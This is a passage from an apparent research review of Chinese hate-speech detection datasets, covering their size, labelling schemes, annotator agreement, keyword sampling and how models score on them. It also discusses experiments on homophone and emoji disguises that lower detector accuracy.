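Civil Comments is more than 50 times the size of COLD. Counting the Taiwanese political collection would narrow the gap to about six to one, but that collection covers only one subject. COLD is larger than either of the other two English datasets, both of which are widely used. English is therefore ahead in size mainly because it has a few exceptionally large collections and many smaller ones, not because a typical English dataset is much bigger than a typical Chinese one.

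Very large datasets also tend to have weaker labels. Wang and colleagues found seven with millions of entries, none of them in Chinese. Six of these recorded only which comments the host platform's moderators had removed or kept. Those decisions reflect how the platform applied its rules, which may differ from a researcher's definition of hate speech. The English part of OffensEval-2020, a research competition, has just over nine million tweets, but software assigned their labels. The comparable Chinese dataset is AugCOLD, and the English one is about eight times larger.

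The difference in label detail is smaller. Both languages have datasets that mark individual words. The English dataset HateXplain records which words led annotators to their decision, and the Chinese dataset STATE ToxiCN links each attack to its target. Most English datasets are less detailed than either. Of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' review, 34 divide posts into only two classes, such as hateful and not hateful.

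Chinese datasets can also label targets that reviews of the mostly English literature leave out. ToxiCN has categories for attacks based on gender, race, region and sexual orientation, and one for everything else. Yu and colleagues sorted targets into eleven categories, including nationality, religion and social class, but none covers regions within a country. A detector trained on an English dataset is therefore unlikely to learn much about hostility toward people from Henan. ToxiCN, however, has no separate category for religion or disability.

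English has an advantage in reusable word lists, such as Hatebase, which is multilingual but largely English. Chinese has some too, including the downloadable lexicon of 3,016 abusive terms that comes with SWSR.

### Platforms, regions and scripts

Ren and colleagues note that the better Chinese datasets come mainly from Weibo and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. They rank Baidu Tieba, a network of forums where users can post anonymously, as the most toxic of the large Chinese platforms, and describe the abuse on Kuaishou, a short-video service, as crude and direct. On RedNote, hostility is often veiled and concerns appearance or relations between men and women. A detector trained on Weibo and Zhihu may do much worse on these platforms, just as English classifiers did on unfamiliar datasets. Ren and colleagues based the ranking on their reading of platform features, public reports and well-known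 incidents, so it is only a rough guide to how much abuse each site contains.

Some newer collections in the inventory use posts from other platforms, such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Bilibili, a video site popular with young people. However, several of these datasets label sarcasm. English data is also narrow. Twitter supplied posts for 55% of the datasets that Yu and colleagues reviewed. The whole field relies too heavily on one or two websites, but English has enough datasets that dozens come from other sources.

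Counting datasets by language can also hide differences between regions. Tonneau and colleagues used location data to find out where the people who posted the tweets in English datasets lived. They could identify a country for only 8% of the posts, but most of those came from the United States and the United Kingdom, a far larger share than these countries have of English speakers. Nigerian or Indian English may therefore be poorly covered even though English as a whole has the most data.

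Chinese datasets are similarly skewed toward the mainland. Both profanity datasets in the inventory draw partly on Taiwanese sources, including PTT, a bulletin board. Ren and colleagues consider them poorly suited to mainland platforms because swearing differs between the two places. The same difference should make mainland datasets less useful in Taiwan. Converting ToxiCN from simplified to traditional characters would not add Taiwanese slang, political nicknames or local targets.

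For Singapore, Wang and colleagues list one set of test sentences, which they classify under Singlish, Malay and Tamil. Ren and colleagues identify no dataset in their inventory as Cantonese, the language of most people in Hong Kong. But they set out to review mainland platforms, so this is only weak evidence that no Cantonese dataset exists.

### Images and replies to hate speech

Text-only datasets miss posts in which a harmless caption becomes hateful next to a particular picture. Das and colleagues describe two large English datasets that pair text with images. MMHS150K contains 150,000 tweets with images, about a quarter of them hateful. Hateful Memes, from Facebook's AI researchers, contains 10,000 memes. Some have matched versions in which changing only the text or only the picture removes the hateful meaning, so a detector needs both to classify them correctly.

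Only two datasets in Ren and colleagues' inventory go beyond text. Both combine speech with written words and collect sarcasm from talk shows, with 6,124 and 2,725 examples, and neither is about hate speech. Ren and colleagues see a significant gap between such resources and the many images and short videos on Chinese platforms. Their review concentrates on written comments, so it may well have missed some Chinese meme datasets.

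Counterspeech means replying to a hateful post to challenge it, rather than deleting it. Bennie and colleagues describe PANDA as the first Chinese dataset to pair such replies with the posts they answer. They used a version of Meta's Llama model to score how hateful posts from COLD, SWSR and CHSD were, and kept 2,974 longer posts that scored above the midpoint of the scale. They then generated replies with several language models and used another, JudgeLM, to select the four best for each post, which produced about 12,000 pairs.

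Four annotators then began choosing the best reply for each post and editing it where necessary, but they completed only 785 posts. One English dataset alone has 5,003 expert-reviewed pairs. The unreviewed part of PANDA is a poor substitute for reviewed data, because JudgeLM tended to rank the replies that people preferred below other machine-written ones. It seemed to rank replies higher when they repeated much of the hateful post in nicer words, while the annotators preferred replies that addressed the post's reasoning.

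The annotators also checked whether the 785 posts were hateful. They confirmed only 41.3% as hate speech, and judged 31.0% to be counterspeech and 27.7% to be neither. Bennie and colleagues take this as a sign of poor labelling in the original datasets, but some of the disagreement comes from how they selected posts. They kept COLD's attacks on individuals, which need not be hate speech, and preferred longer posts, which may be more likely to quote a hateful view in order to argue with it. Different definitions of hate speech cannot easily explain why so many posts were counterspeech, but the sample is too unusual to give an error rate for the three datasets as a whole.

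### Is Chinese data still scarce?

A fairer comparison with English applies the same rules to both languages. Yu and colleagues did not search for sarcasm datasets, but they counted new annotations of old posts. Without its sarcasm entries, Ren and colleagues' inventory has 21 datasets. Adding CHSD, the Taiwanese collection and the RedNote comments brings the total to 24. English had 298 almost four years earlier, so its lead is at least twelve to one, and probably larger by now.

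The count of 24 datasets for Chinese is close to Yu and colleagues' 2022 counts for Russian (25), French (22) and German (20). By this measure, English is the exception, and Chinese is in much the same position as other major languages, although it seems to have got there later. Das and colleagues call every language except English low-resource. This groups Chinese with Burmese, for which they cite a dataset of 226 examples.

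"Scarce" is therefore still accurate as a comparison with English, but misleading if it suggests that developers have little Chinese text to train on. They lack independent data on hate speech specifically. Anyone who wants public examples of attacks on several kinds of group will probably end up using COLD, ToxiCN or something derived from them. Detailed labels now exist, but Ren and colleagues say that the cost of marking individual words or whole discussions severely limits the size of such datasets.

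Datasets are also hard to keep available and up to date. Of the 251 datasets that Yu and colleagues found described as available, 21 were behind links that no longer worked. Those that can still be downloaded go out of date as slang changes. Ren and colleagues note that a homophone annotators labelled neutral one year may be a hostile code word the next, and that this change takes less time than building a dataset. English has the same problem, but more new datasets are released in English to make up for it. COLD dates from 2022 and ToxiCN from 2023, so neither contains expressions that appeared later, and relabelling the same posts cannot add them.

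## Labelling studies: what the main Chinese datasets mark, and how models score on them

A detector can learn only the distinctions labelled in its training data. The earlier Chinese datasets mostly mark whether a sentence contains swearing or whether a post is offensive. The most detailed dataset marks the target of a remark, the words used about that target, whether the remark is hateful, and which group it concerns. A moderator can learn much more from these labels, but models score far lower on them.

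### Swearwords, sexism and offensive posts

Yang and Lin (2020) built *TOCP* from about two million sentences from PTT, the Taiwanese bulletin board, and the chat rooms of Twitch, a live-streaming site. They sampled 16,450 of the sentences that contained known profane keywords. Ten undergraduates marked where each profane expression began and ended and suggested a milder wording. They found 17,578 expressions in 14,285 of the sentences.

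Word-level labels in Chinese predate STATE ToxiCN, but the earlier labels mark profanity, not hate speech. Swearing in admiration gets the same label as swearing at an ethnic group. When two annotators disagreed, Yang and Lin chose the answer that seemed more correct, and their account of the labelling includes no agreement score.

Yang and Lin's best model found the exact expressions with an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for hand-written rules. One network scored 0.84 when it read single characters but only 0.67 when it read whole words. They blame the lower score on word segmentation, which often fails on newly invented swearwords.

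The same university laboratory, NTOU NLP Lab, also released *TOCAB*, an abusive-language dataset of 121,344 comment sentences on 1,000 PTT posts. Each sentence is labelled as abusive or not, and abusive sentences also have one or more of six class labels: sex, body or mind, politics, race or nationality, general insults, and other. The race or nationality class also covers region and mother tongue, so a detector trained on these labels cannot learn to tell regional hostility from racism.

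TOCAB's most useful feature is that it includes the annotators' votes. In one published example, a comment received five votes for racial or national abuse, three for abuse about body or mind and two for general insult, and the final label lists only the first two classes. Researchers can apply a stricter or looser labelling rule to the votes. Most datasets publish only the final label, so readers can't see how close the decision was.

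*SWSR* covers only sexism. Its builders searched Weibo for posts from 2015 to 2020 that contained any of seven keywords, such as "feminism" and "sexual harassment", and labelled the 8,969 comments under those posts, whether or not the comments contained a keyword. Three doctoral students marked each comment as sexist or not. They sorted the 3,093 sexist comments into four kinds (stereotypes about appearance, stereotypes about women's role in society, microaggressions and sexual offences) and recorded whether each targeted an individual or a group.

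In a trial round, most disagreements about sexism arose because annotators saw too little context. One annotator marked a comment that "their" brains were smooth enough to skate on as not sexist because it didn't mention women, but the post above it showed that "they" were women. Some annotators also did not know that 婚驴, "marriage donkey", is an insult to married women. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.78. The dataset's main weakness is that it covers only sexism, so a detector trained on it does not learn to recognise attacks on people for their race or region.

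*COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) covers race, gender and region in 37,480 texts from Zhihu and Weibo. The team had 17 annotators but, to save work, used a classifier to propose most of the labels. They trained it on 500 texts they had labelled by hand, used it to score a batch of new texts, and sorted those texts into bins by score. An annotator checked about a tenth of each bin. If at least 90% of the checked labels were correct, the whole bin went into the training data unchanged. Otherwise, an annotator relabelled all of it. The team repeated this cycle six times.

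With this procedure, about one in ten labels in an accepted bin can be wrong. The errors are unlikely to be random, since they occur in texts that the classifier misclassified. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the noise and invite users to relabel the training data.

COLD's 5,323 test texts were labelled more carefully than its training texts. Three annotators labelled each test text and sorted it into one of four categories: attacks on individuals, attacks on groups, anti-bias texts, which oppose prejudice, and other harmless texts. The training texts are labelled only as offensive or not. Researchers can therefore use COLD to test whether a detector identifies attacks on groups, but not to train it to distinguish them from attacks on individuals.

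A BERT model fine-tuned on COLD reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a list of 14,000 sensitive words. But the model classified only 38% of the anti-bias texts as harmless, against 89% of the other harmless texts. Anti-bias texts made up about a fifth of the harmless texts in the test set but about 60% of the false alarms. A typical false alarm is "Women are often discriminated against in the workplace, but I don't think it's right." Deng and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to the first half and ignores the second.

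CDial-Bias, also from 2022, covers social bias in dialogue and uses text from Zhihu. According to Ren and colleagues, its two parts contain 13,394 and 15,013 entries, of which 18.9% and 25.9% are biased. These shares are lower than in SWSR or COLD, so the dataset has plenty of harmless text about social groups but only about 6,400 biased examples. Bias also differs from hate speech, since a polite remark can rest on a prejudice.

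### One sentence through ToxiCN and STATE ToxiCN

For ToxiCN, Lu and colleagues had nine annotators with training in linguistics label 12,011 posts from Zhihu and Tieba, at least three annotators to a post. The annotators answered up to four questions about each post. One of Lu and colleagues' own examples is 我的朋友说河南人经常偷井盖, "my friend said Henan people often steal manhole covers", and it receives these labels:

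| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the post toxic? | Yes |
| Is it hate speech or general offensive language? | Hate speech |
| Which groups does it concern? | People from a region |
| How does it express the hostility? | Reporting |

ToxiCN labels each hateful post as explicit, implicit or reporting. "Reporting" means that the writer passes on or condemns somebody else's hostility without sharing it. ToxiCN still counts these posts as hate speech, and they make up 913 of its 5,645 hateful posts. On regional topics, they are the majority of hateful posts (602 of 1,066).

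COLD labels a post harmless if it describes discrimination in order to condemn it, but ToxiCN may label the same post hate speech. Merging the two datasets to get more training data will therefore train the detector on contradictory labels. Excluding reports of discrimination would also reduce the number of hateful posts in ToxiCN by 16%.

To save work, Lu and colleagues used software to give a provisional toxic label to every post containing an insult from a word list. Annotators kept most of these labels and examined the posts without a listed insult from scratch. The list correctly identified about half of the toxic posts, so a detector can get much of its score on ToxiCN by learning the list.

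Bai and colleagues built STATE ToxiCN by adding span-level labels to ToxiCN posts. Sixteen annotators, at least two to a post, divided the content of each post into quadruples. A quadruple consists of the target, the argument (what the post says about the target), a label for hateful or not, and the group. The sentence about manhole covers would become:

河南人 "Henan people" | 经常偷井盖 "often steal manhole covers" | hateful | region

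A post can contain several quadruples. The 8,029 posts contain 9,533 quadruples, of which 6,063 are hateful. An insult to one person, such as "no one will ever like you, you idiot", also yields a quadruple, but it is labelled "not hateful".

The quadruple shows a moderator exactly which words to look at but, unlike ToxiCN's labels, it cannot record that the writer is quoting a friend. Bai and colleagues also removed posts without a clear target and argument, so vague hostility, which detectors probably find hardest, is rarer in the dataset than in the original posts.

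Chinese datasets gained comparable labels a few years after English ones, but have since caught up. Bai and colleagues list a 2021 dataset that marks the toxic words in 10,629 English comments, and a 2023 dataset that marks both target and argument in 4,673 English tweets. STATE ToxiCN followed in 2025, with more posts than the 2023 dataset and an added label for the group.

### Hard and soft matching

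Scoring a quadruple is harder than scoring a yes-or-no label, because an answer can be nearly right. Suppose a model reads the sentence about Henan and leaves 经常, "often", out of the argument. Bai and colleagues used two scoring rules, which treat this answer differently:

| Model's answer | Hard matching | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| 河南人, 经常偷井盖, hateful, region | Correct | Correct |
| 河南人, 偷井盖, hateful, region | Wrong | Correct |
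| 河南人, 偷井盖, hateful, race | Wrong | Wrong |

Hard matching requires the target and argument to be identical to the annotators' version. Soft matching requires each to have a similarity of at least 0.5. The shortened argument has three of the five characters, which gives 0.6 if we divide by the length of the longer string. Another common measure, twice the shared characters divided by the combined length, gives 0.75. The answer passes soft matching by either measure. Under hard matching, it counts as both a wrong answer and a missed quadruple.

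Hard matching is too strict for most practical purposes, because a moderator would hardly care about the missing "often". Soft matching, however, can be too lenient. If a post said that Henan people do *not* steal manhole covers, a model could leave out the single character for "not" and its wording would still count as a match, although it would probably get the hateful label wrong.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 6,424 posts and tested them on the other 1,605. They also prompted six larger models with instructions and two examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the best fine-tuned model and the best prompted model, chosen by their hard-matching scores on full quadruples.

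| What the model must get right | LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned: hard / soft | DeepSeek-v3, prompted: hard / soft |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 64.07 / 73.74 | 48.16 / 59.25 |
| Argument | 36.72 / 70.82 | 22.79 / 59.38 |
| Target and argument | 31.64 / 60.88 | 18.68 / 46.40 |
| Both, plus hateful or not | 27.04 / 51.62 | 14.95 / 37.19 |
| Full quadruple | 24.27 / 46.08 | 11.48 / 27.38 |

LLaMA3-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best hard score overall. ShieldGemma-9B, a Google model made for content safety, did slightly better on soft matching, with 47.14. DeepSeek-v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, led the prompted models on both measures.

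Hard and soft scores differ most for the argument. LLaMA3-8B found roughly the right words about 71% of the time under soft scoring, but the exact words only 37% of the time. Arguments are longer than targets and have less obvious boundaries. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to Chinese's flexible word order and lack of spaces. But they did not run the same task in English, where annotators must also decide whether a word like "often" belongs to the attack.

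Bai and colleagues attribute the prompted models' low scores mainly to trouble finding the target and argument, but the table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Under soft matching, LLaMA3-8B loses about a quarter of its score when it also has to judge hatefulness and name the group, while the prompted DeepSeek-v3 loses about 40%. DeepSeek-v3 was therefore also worse at reproducing the annotators' judgements about pairs it had already found.

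Some of that loss may come from the prompt. Its instructions put the hateful label before the group, but its hateful example put the group first. A model that copied the example would have given its answers in the wrong order, and Bai and colleagues do not say whether their scoring corrected for this. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage, because the researchers used test-set scores to choose each model's learning rate, which controls how strongly each training example changes the model.

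Llama 3, GPT-4o and the other models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results still show how much a small model gained from a few thousand detailed labels, but not how well a current large model would perform.

### Later scores

Whole-post scores have risen only a little since the datasets appeared. In 2023, Lu and colleagues' best model identified toxic posts in ToxiCN with an F1 of 0.81, weighted by class size. Its score fell as the labels became more specific, to 0.78 for the type of toxicity, 0.73 for the targeted group and 0.57 for the form of expression. All their models missed a post claiming that 400 points in the university entrance exam gets a Beijing student into Tsinghua, one of China's top universities. To see the hostility, a reader has to know that 400 out of 750 is a low score and recognise that the writer is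 accusing Beijingers of unfair privilege.

Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, report newer results for both datasets. The table gives macro-F1 on the yes-or-no question, out of 100.

| Model | COLD | ToxiCN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| RoBERTa with ToxiTrace | 83.7 | 83.6 |

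RoBERTa is a relative of BERT with about 100 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has about 80 times as many and did no better after fine-tuning. The prompted models trailed by roughly ten points or more. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 64% of the toxic posts in ToxiCN. Since ToxiCN counts reports of other people's prejudice as toxic, some of these misses may reflect a reasonable reading of the posts rather than a failure to understand them.

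ToxiTrace's larger contribution is a way to find the toxic words without human span-level labels. Its training has four steps:

1. RoBERTa learns from ordinary yes-or-no labels.
2. For each toxic post, the software calculates how strongly each character affects the model's answer and selects unbroken runs of influential characters.
3. A large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the post and these runs and corrects their boundaries.
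4. RoBERTa trains again, with a penalty if characters outside the corrected runs influence its answer too much or those inside too little. It also learns to match each post with a machine-written explanation of why it is toxic or harmless.

After training, the small model runs on its own. Li and colleagues tested it on 2,533 toxic posts from CNTP, a dataset that Yang and colleagues published in 2025, and counted an answer as correct if it overlapped the human-marked words by more than half. ToxiTrace reached an F1 of 77.9, the same as a prompted Qwen3-8B and a little below the 80.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro. ToxiTrace finished the whole test in about two minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for Qwen3-8B and an hour and a half for Gemini. Plain RoBERTa scored 52.3 when the software took the most influential 15% of characters and 65.1 when it looked for unbroken runs, so much of the improvement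 came from treating neighbouring characters as one expression.

The 77.9 on CNTP and the 46 or 47 on STATE ToxiCN are not comparable. Every post in the CNTP test is toxic, and the model only has to find the toxic words, without linking them to a target, deciding whether they are hateful or naming the group.

### How annotator disagreement limits scores

Where annotators disagreed, some of the labels are close to arbitrary, so no model can predict them reliably. The table lists the reported annotator agreement for five datasets.

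| Dataset | Main question | Finer labels |
|---|---|---|
| SWSR | 82.3% (sexist or not) | 76.8% (kind), 85.5% (type of target) |
| COLD, test set | 0.82 (offensive or not) | 0.76 (four kinds) |
| ToxiCN | 0.62 (toxic or not) | 0.75 (type), 0.65 (group), 0.68 (expression) |
| STATE ToxiCN | 0.68 (hateful or not) | 0.65 (target), 0.61 (argument), 0.75 (group) |
| Four-platform test set | 0.55 (harmless, openly or implicitly offensive) | None |

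The last row comes from *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (Ren, Zhao and Wang, 2026). The figures for COLD, ToxiCN and STATE ToxiCN are Fleiss' kappa. The SWSR paper describes its figures as Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two annotators, but gives separate values of 71.8% for sexist comments and 96.1% for the others. With two labels, kappa is the same for both, so SWSR's figures may be plain percentages of agreement and should not be compared with the rest.

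STATE ToxiCN's agreement score of 0.75 for the group is inflated because Bai and colleagues discarded the group label whenever annotators disagreed about whether a quadruple was hateful, which removed many of the hard cases. Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, on the words of the argument. Hard matching therefore requires a model to reproduce boundaries that trained annotators often drew differently. Bai and colleagues don't report a human annotator's score under the same rule, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 24 and 100 a model could close.

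For ToxiCN's yes-or-no label, a rough limit is possible to calculate. About 54% of its posts are toxic, so two annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.62 then means that two annotators agreed on about 81% of the posts. What this implies for a detector depends on why they disagreed:

- Suppose every post has a right answer and annotators make independent slips. Each of them is then right about 89% of the time, and the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. A perfect detector would score about 97%.
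- Suppose instead that 62% of the posts are clear and the other 38% are so ambiguous that each annotator in effect tosses a coin. The majority label for an ambiguous post is then also a coin toss, which a detector can match only half the time. The best possible score is about 81%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. ToxiTrace's best accuracy on ToxiCN is 84%, slightly above the lower limit, so at least some of the disagreement must come from slips or patterns a model can learn. But the room for improvement may be much smaller than the remaining 16 points. ToxiTrace's gain of about one point over plain RoBERTa could mean that it detects toxicity better, or only that it reproduces these particular annotators' judgements more closely.

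Using more annotators would reduce the effect of accidental labelling errors, but not of ambiguity. Showing annotators the surrounding discussion would help more with posts that are ambiguous only because context is missing, such as SWSR's comment about smooth brains. A detector would then need the same context to have a fair chance of matching their labels.

COLD and ToxiCN are both in Chinese, draw partly on the same website and cover similar subjects, yet their kappas differ by 0.2. Definitions, post selection and annotator training evidently affect agreement a great deal, and comparing languages would require holding them constant. Low agreement is therefore not evidence that Chinese is harder to judge than English.

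### What keyword sampling does to a dataset

Offensive posts are rare on moderated platforms, so researchers who label a random sample spend most of their time on harmless posts. Nearly all of these datasets therefore use posts found by keyword search. This saves labelling time, but it affects what detectors learn and how they score.

The most obvious effect is on the share of offensive text. Only 2.7% of the sentences that Yang and Lin collected contained a profane keyword, but 87% of those in TOCP contain profanity. About half of the texts in COLD and ToxiCN are offensive. A detector that looks reliable on such data can be wrong about most of the ordinary posts it flags. Ren, Zhao and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa on COLD, and on COLD's test set it missed 12% of the offensive texts and flagged 23% of the harmless ones. About 72% of its flags were correct. If the same error rates held for 1,000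 posts of which 20 were offensive, it would catch 18 of those and wrongly flag about 223 harmless posts, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, because ordinary posts seldom mention the groups that COLD's harmless texts discuss.

Collecting posts by keyword also creates false associations. Lu and colleagues searched for posts on gender, race, region and sexual orientation, and more than half of what they found was toxic, so in such data the name of a group is a sign of toxicity. All their models flagged the harmless sentence "He has posted before that he is gay", in which the writer abbreviated the word for "gay" to its pinyin initials. A detector that makes this error will silence members of the groups it is meant to protect.

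Keyword searches also miss unfamiliar expressions. Some dataset builders worked around this by including texts that didn't have to match a keyword. SWSR's labelled comments were posted under the matching posts, and Deng and colleagues took some of COLD's texts from discussions on related topics, so about 10% of COLD contains none of the keywords. These texts still come from discussions that the researchers expected to be hostile.

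Platforms filter posts before researchers collect them. Lu and colleagues tried to include Weibo in ToxiCN but gave up because its filters left too few posts on race and sexual orientation. Datasets from moderated platforms probably contain a smaller share of plain abuse, and a larger share of indirect hostility, than what people originally wrote.

### COLD's labels on other platforms

Ren, Zhao and Wang tested how well a detector trained on COLD works on other posts. They collected new comments from Weibo and RedNote and took existing Tieba and Zhihu comments from ToxiCN, using 500 from each platform. Annotators labelled each comment as harmless, openly offensive or implicitly offensive, and the researchers merged the two offensive classes for the test. The table shows the F1 score for offensive text and the miss rate.

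| Test data | F1 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.79 | 12% |
| Zhihu | 0.56 | 47% |
| Tieba | 0.55 | 51% |
| Weibo | 0.43 | 66% |
| RedNote | 0.22 | 86% |

The detector did worst on RedNote, which is not in COLD, but it also did badly on Weibo, one of COLD's two sources. Ren, Zhao and Wang point to differences in date, topic and how the text was prepared. Many of the missed comments use irony or metaphor. For example, one commenter asked why somebody who will die in the end doesn't carry a coffin around every day.

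Two features of the study make the drop harder to interpret. The researchers deleted everything except Chinese characters before training, which removed the digits, Latin letters and emoji that many disguises use. The new labels are also uncertain, with a kappa of only 0.55. When the researchers reviewed 192 cases in which the detector and the label disagreed, they judged 59% to be the detector's mistakes, 22% borderline and 18% wrong labels. The detector is therefore clearly worse on the new posts, but perhaps by less than the drop in scores.

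Ren, Zhao and Wang improved the detector by training it further on 320 labelled comments that it had misclassified, either with high confidence or while nearly undecided. The average macro-F1 across platforms rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Training on 320 randomly chosen comments instead lowered it to 0.37, which they attribute to overfitting to a few examples. After the targeted training, the detector raised more false alarms on Weibo, where its overall accuracy fell from 71% to 65%, and it still missed about half of the offensive comments on RedNote.

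## Controlled experiments: words replaced by others that sound alike

The comments that COLD-trained detectors handled badly differed from COLD in date, topic and style as well as spelling. To isolate the effect of spelling, researchers take labelled sentences, replace some characters with others that sound the same, and run the same detector on both versions. The intended meaning and correct label don't change, so a lower score on the second version is due to the spelling.

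### The same sentences before and after replacement

The best-known experiment is ToxiCloakCN, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2024. They took 4,582 sentences from ToxiCN, half of them offensive, and used a dictionary of homophones to replace about 30% of the characters in each. They chose this rate because higher rates made the sentences hard to understand and lower rates changed too little. In another version, they replaced words with emoji, chosen by meaning if the emoji dictionary had an entry and by sound if it didn't.

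The table gives macro-F1 scores. GPT-4o worked from instructions alone, and the four models below it were fine-tuned on COLD. All the instructions were in Chinese.

| Detector | Original sentences | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| COLDetector, a BERT model | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
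| Word list | 0.300 | 0.003 | Not tested |

The language models' scores fell by 0.01 to 0.07. GPT-4o still scored higher on the altered sentences than any fine-tuned model did on the originals. The wording of the instructions could affect scores more than the disguise did. When Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its instructions in English, it scored 0.621 on the emoji sentences instead of 0.754. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

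The word list did badly even on the original sentences because of how the researchers chose them. Every offensive sentence contained a word from ToxiCN's list of insults, and the researchers preferred harmless sentences that contained one too, so a list cannot tell the two groups apart. If it flagged every sentence, its macro-F1 would be 0.33, close to the reported 0.300. A different list reached 0.54 on COLD's test set, where the sentences were not chosen this way.

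The score of 0.003 is harder to explain. A list that no longer matched anything would label every sentence harmless, be right about all the harmless ones, and again score 0.33. To score 0.003, it would have to be wrong about almost every sentence in both classes. The figure may be the F1 for offensive sentences alone. If so, the replacements did hide nearly every listed word, but the two scores in that row are not directly comparable.

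Xiao and colleagues report only macro-F1, so it is unclear whether the language models missed more offensive sentences or wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The replacements also changed harmless words around an insult, which a reader would normally use to work out what the insult is. In the Google Maps reviews that Wan and colleagues collected, most coded expressions were single phrases, and the text around them was usually enough to decode them. Some of the drop in scores on ToxiCloakCN may therefore come from changes to the surrounding text.

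A correct label doesn't prove that a model has recognized the original word behind a homophone. GPT-4o correctly labeled one altered sentence offensive, but it interpreted a disguised word as a reference to domestic violence, and human readers found no such reference. It also misjudged a sentence containing 奇趣蛋 (a chocolate egg with a toy inside), which some writers use as an insult for overweight women. That word was in its normal spelling, so the error may have had little to do with homophones.

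The fine-tuned models' error rates changed less for regional hostility than for other kinds. Xiao and colleagues suggest that COLD may contain little regional material, although region is one of the three subjects it covers. A simpler explanation is that the comparison is imprecise, because only 207 of the offensive sentences concerned regions.

### Disguises that people actually wrote

Matching characters by pinyin without tones produces predictable substitutes, and Guo and colleagues argue that it misses the looser and more inventive ones that people use. For *PCR-ToxiCN*, they collected 500 comments from RedNote, each with at least one word respelled by sound. Half are offensive and half are harmless, so a detector cannot do well by treating odd spelling as a sign of hostility. One harmless example is 我不李姐, literally "I'm not Miss Li", which sounds like "I don't understand".

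Three native speakers labelled the comments, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.815. This is higher than ToxiCN's 0.62, partly because the researchers removed comments that were unclear without context. The next table shows results for some of the prompted models.

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 2% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 6% | 70% |
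| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 15% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 43% | 14% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 46% | 8% | 73% |

The models missed offensive comments far more often than they wrongly flagged inoffensive ones, although the standard instructions included a warning that the text might contain homophones. Guo and colleagues emphasise that the best F1 for offensive comments was only 0.672, from o3-mini. F1 is a poor guide here because flagging all 500 comments would score 0.667. Accuracy is more informative, since flagging everything would be only 50% accurate.

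Qwen2.5-72B scored much lower on comments that replaced characters with other characters (F1 of 0.57) than on those that used Latin letters (0.89). Some letter disguises are fixed abbreviations that probably appear many times in training data. The scores for digits (0.74) and for mixtures of methods (0.88) are less reliable because each group has only about 30 comments.

Character replacement can leave a sentence that makes perfect sense, as in Guo and colleagues' example 大厦避风了, "this building is sheltered from the wind". When they told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its answer was that this was an ordinary description with no homophones. Guo and colleagues think character replacement is hard because it disrupts the meaning of the text, but this example points to a different problem.

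Step-by-step instructions made every model tested miss more of the comments it should have flagged. GPT-4o's misses rose from 141 to 157 out of 250, with no change in false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B's misses rose from 104 to 132, but its false alarms fell from 38 to 15, so its accuracy dropped by only about one point. The reasoning mostly made that model less likely to flag any comment. o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which are trained to reason before answering, had the best F1 scores, so reasoning itself is not the problem.

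Disguises that people use online may be harder to detect than those generated by rules. Converted to macro-F1, GPT-4o's result is 0.68 on the RedNote comments, compared with 0.73 on ToxiCloakCN's homophones. But the two tests also differ in platform, instructions and the choice of harmless text. More importantly, Guo and colleagues had no version of the comments in plain spelling, so some of the 141 comments that GPT-4o missed might have gone undetected even without a disguise.

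### Adding pinyin to the input

Xiao and colleagues tested whether adding pinyin, which shows pronunciation, would help models misled by the characters. They reported that it lowered all models' scores on the altered sentences, but their figures show small gains for GPT-4o. The table gives macro-F1 without and with pinyin.

| Model and language of instructions | Homophones | Original sentences |
|---|---|---|
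| GPT-4o, Chinese | 0.727 → 0.741 | 0.796 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.709 → 0.719 | 0.764 → 0.761 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Chinese | 0.666 → 0.638 | 0.689 → 0.672 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, Chinese | 0.669 → 0.649 | 0.700 → 0.700 |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese | 0.669 → 0.651 | 0.691 → 0.690 |

GPT-4o's gains of 0.010 and 0.014 on the disguised sentences when pinyin was added could be due to chance. With Chinese instructions, the added pinyin lowered its score on ordinary spelling by 0.033, more than it gained on the disguised sentences. Xiao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the pinyin alone. Since homophones share their pinyin, the original and altered sentences should have looked almost the same, yet its scores differed by 0.018 with Chinese instructions and 0.029 with English ones. Inexact replacements may explain part of the difference.

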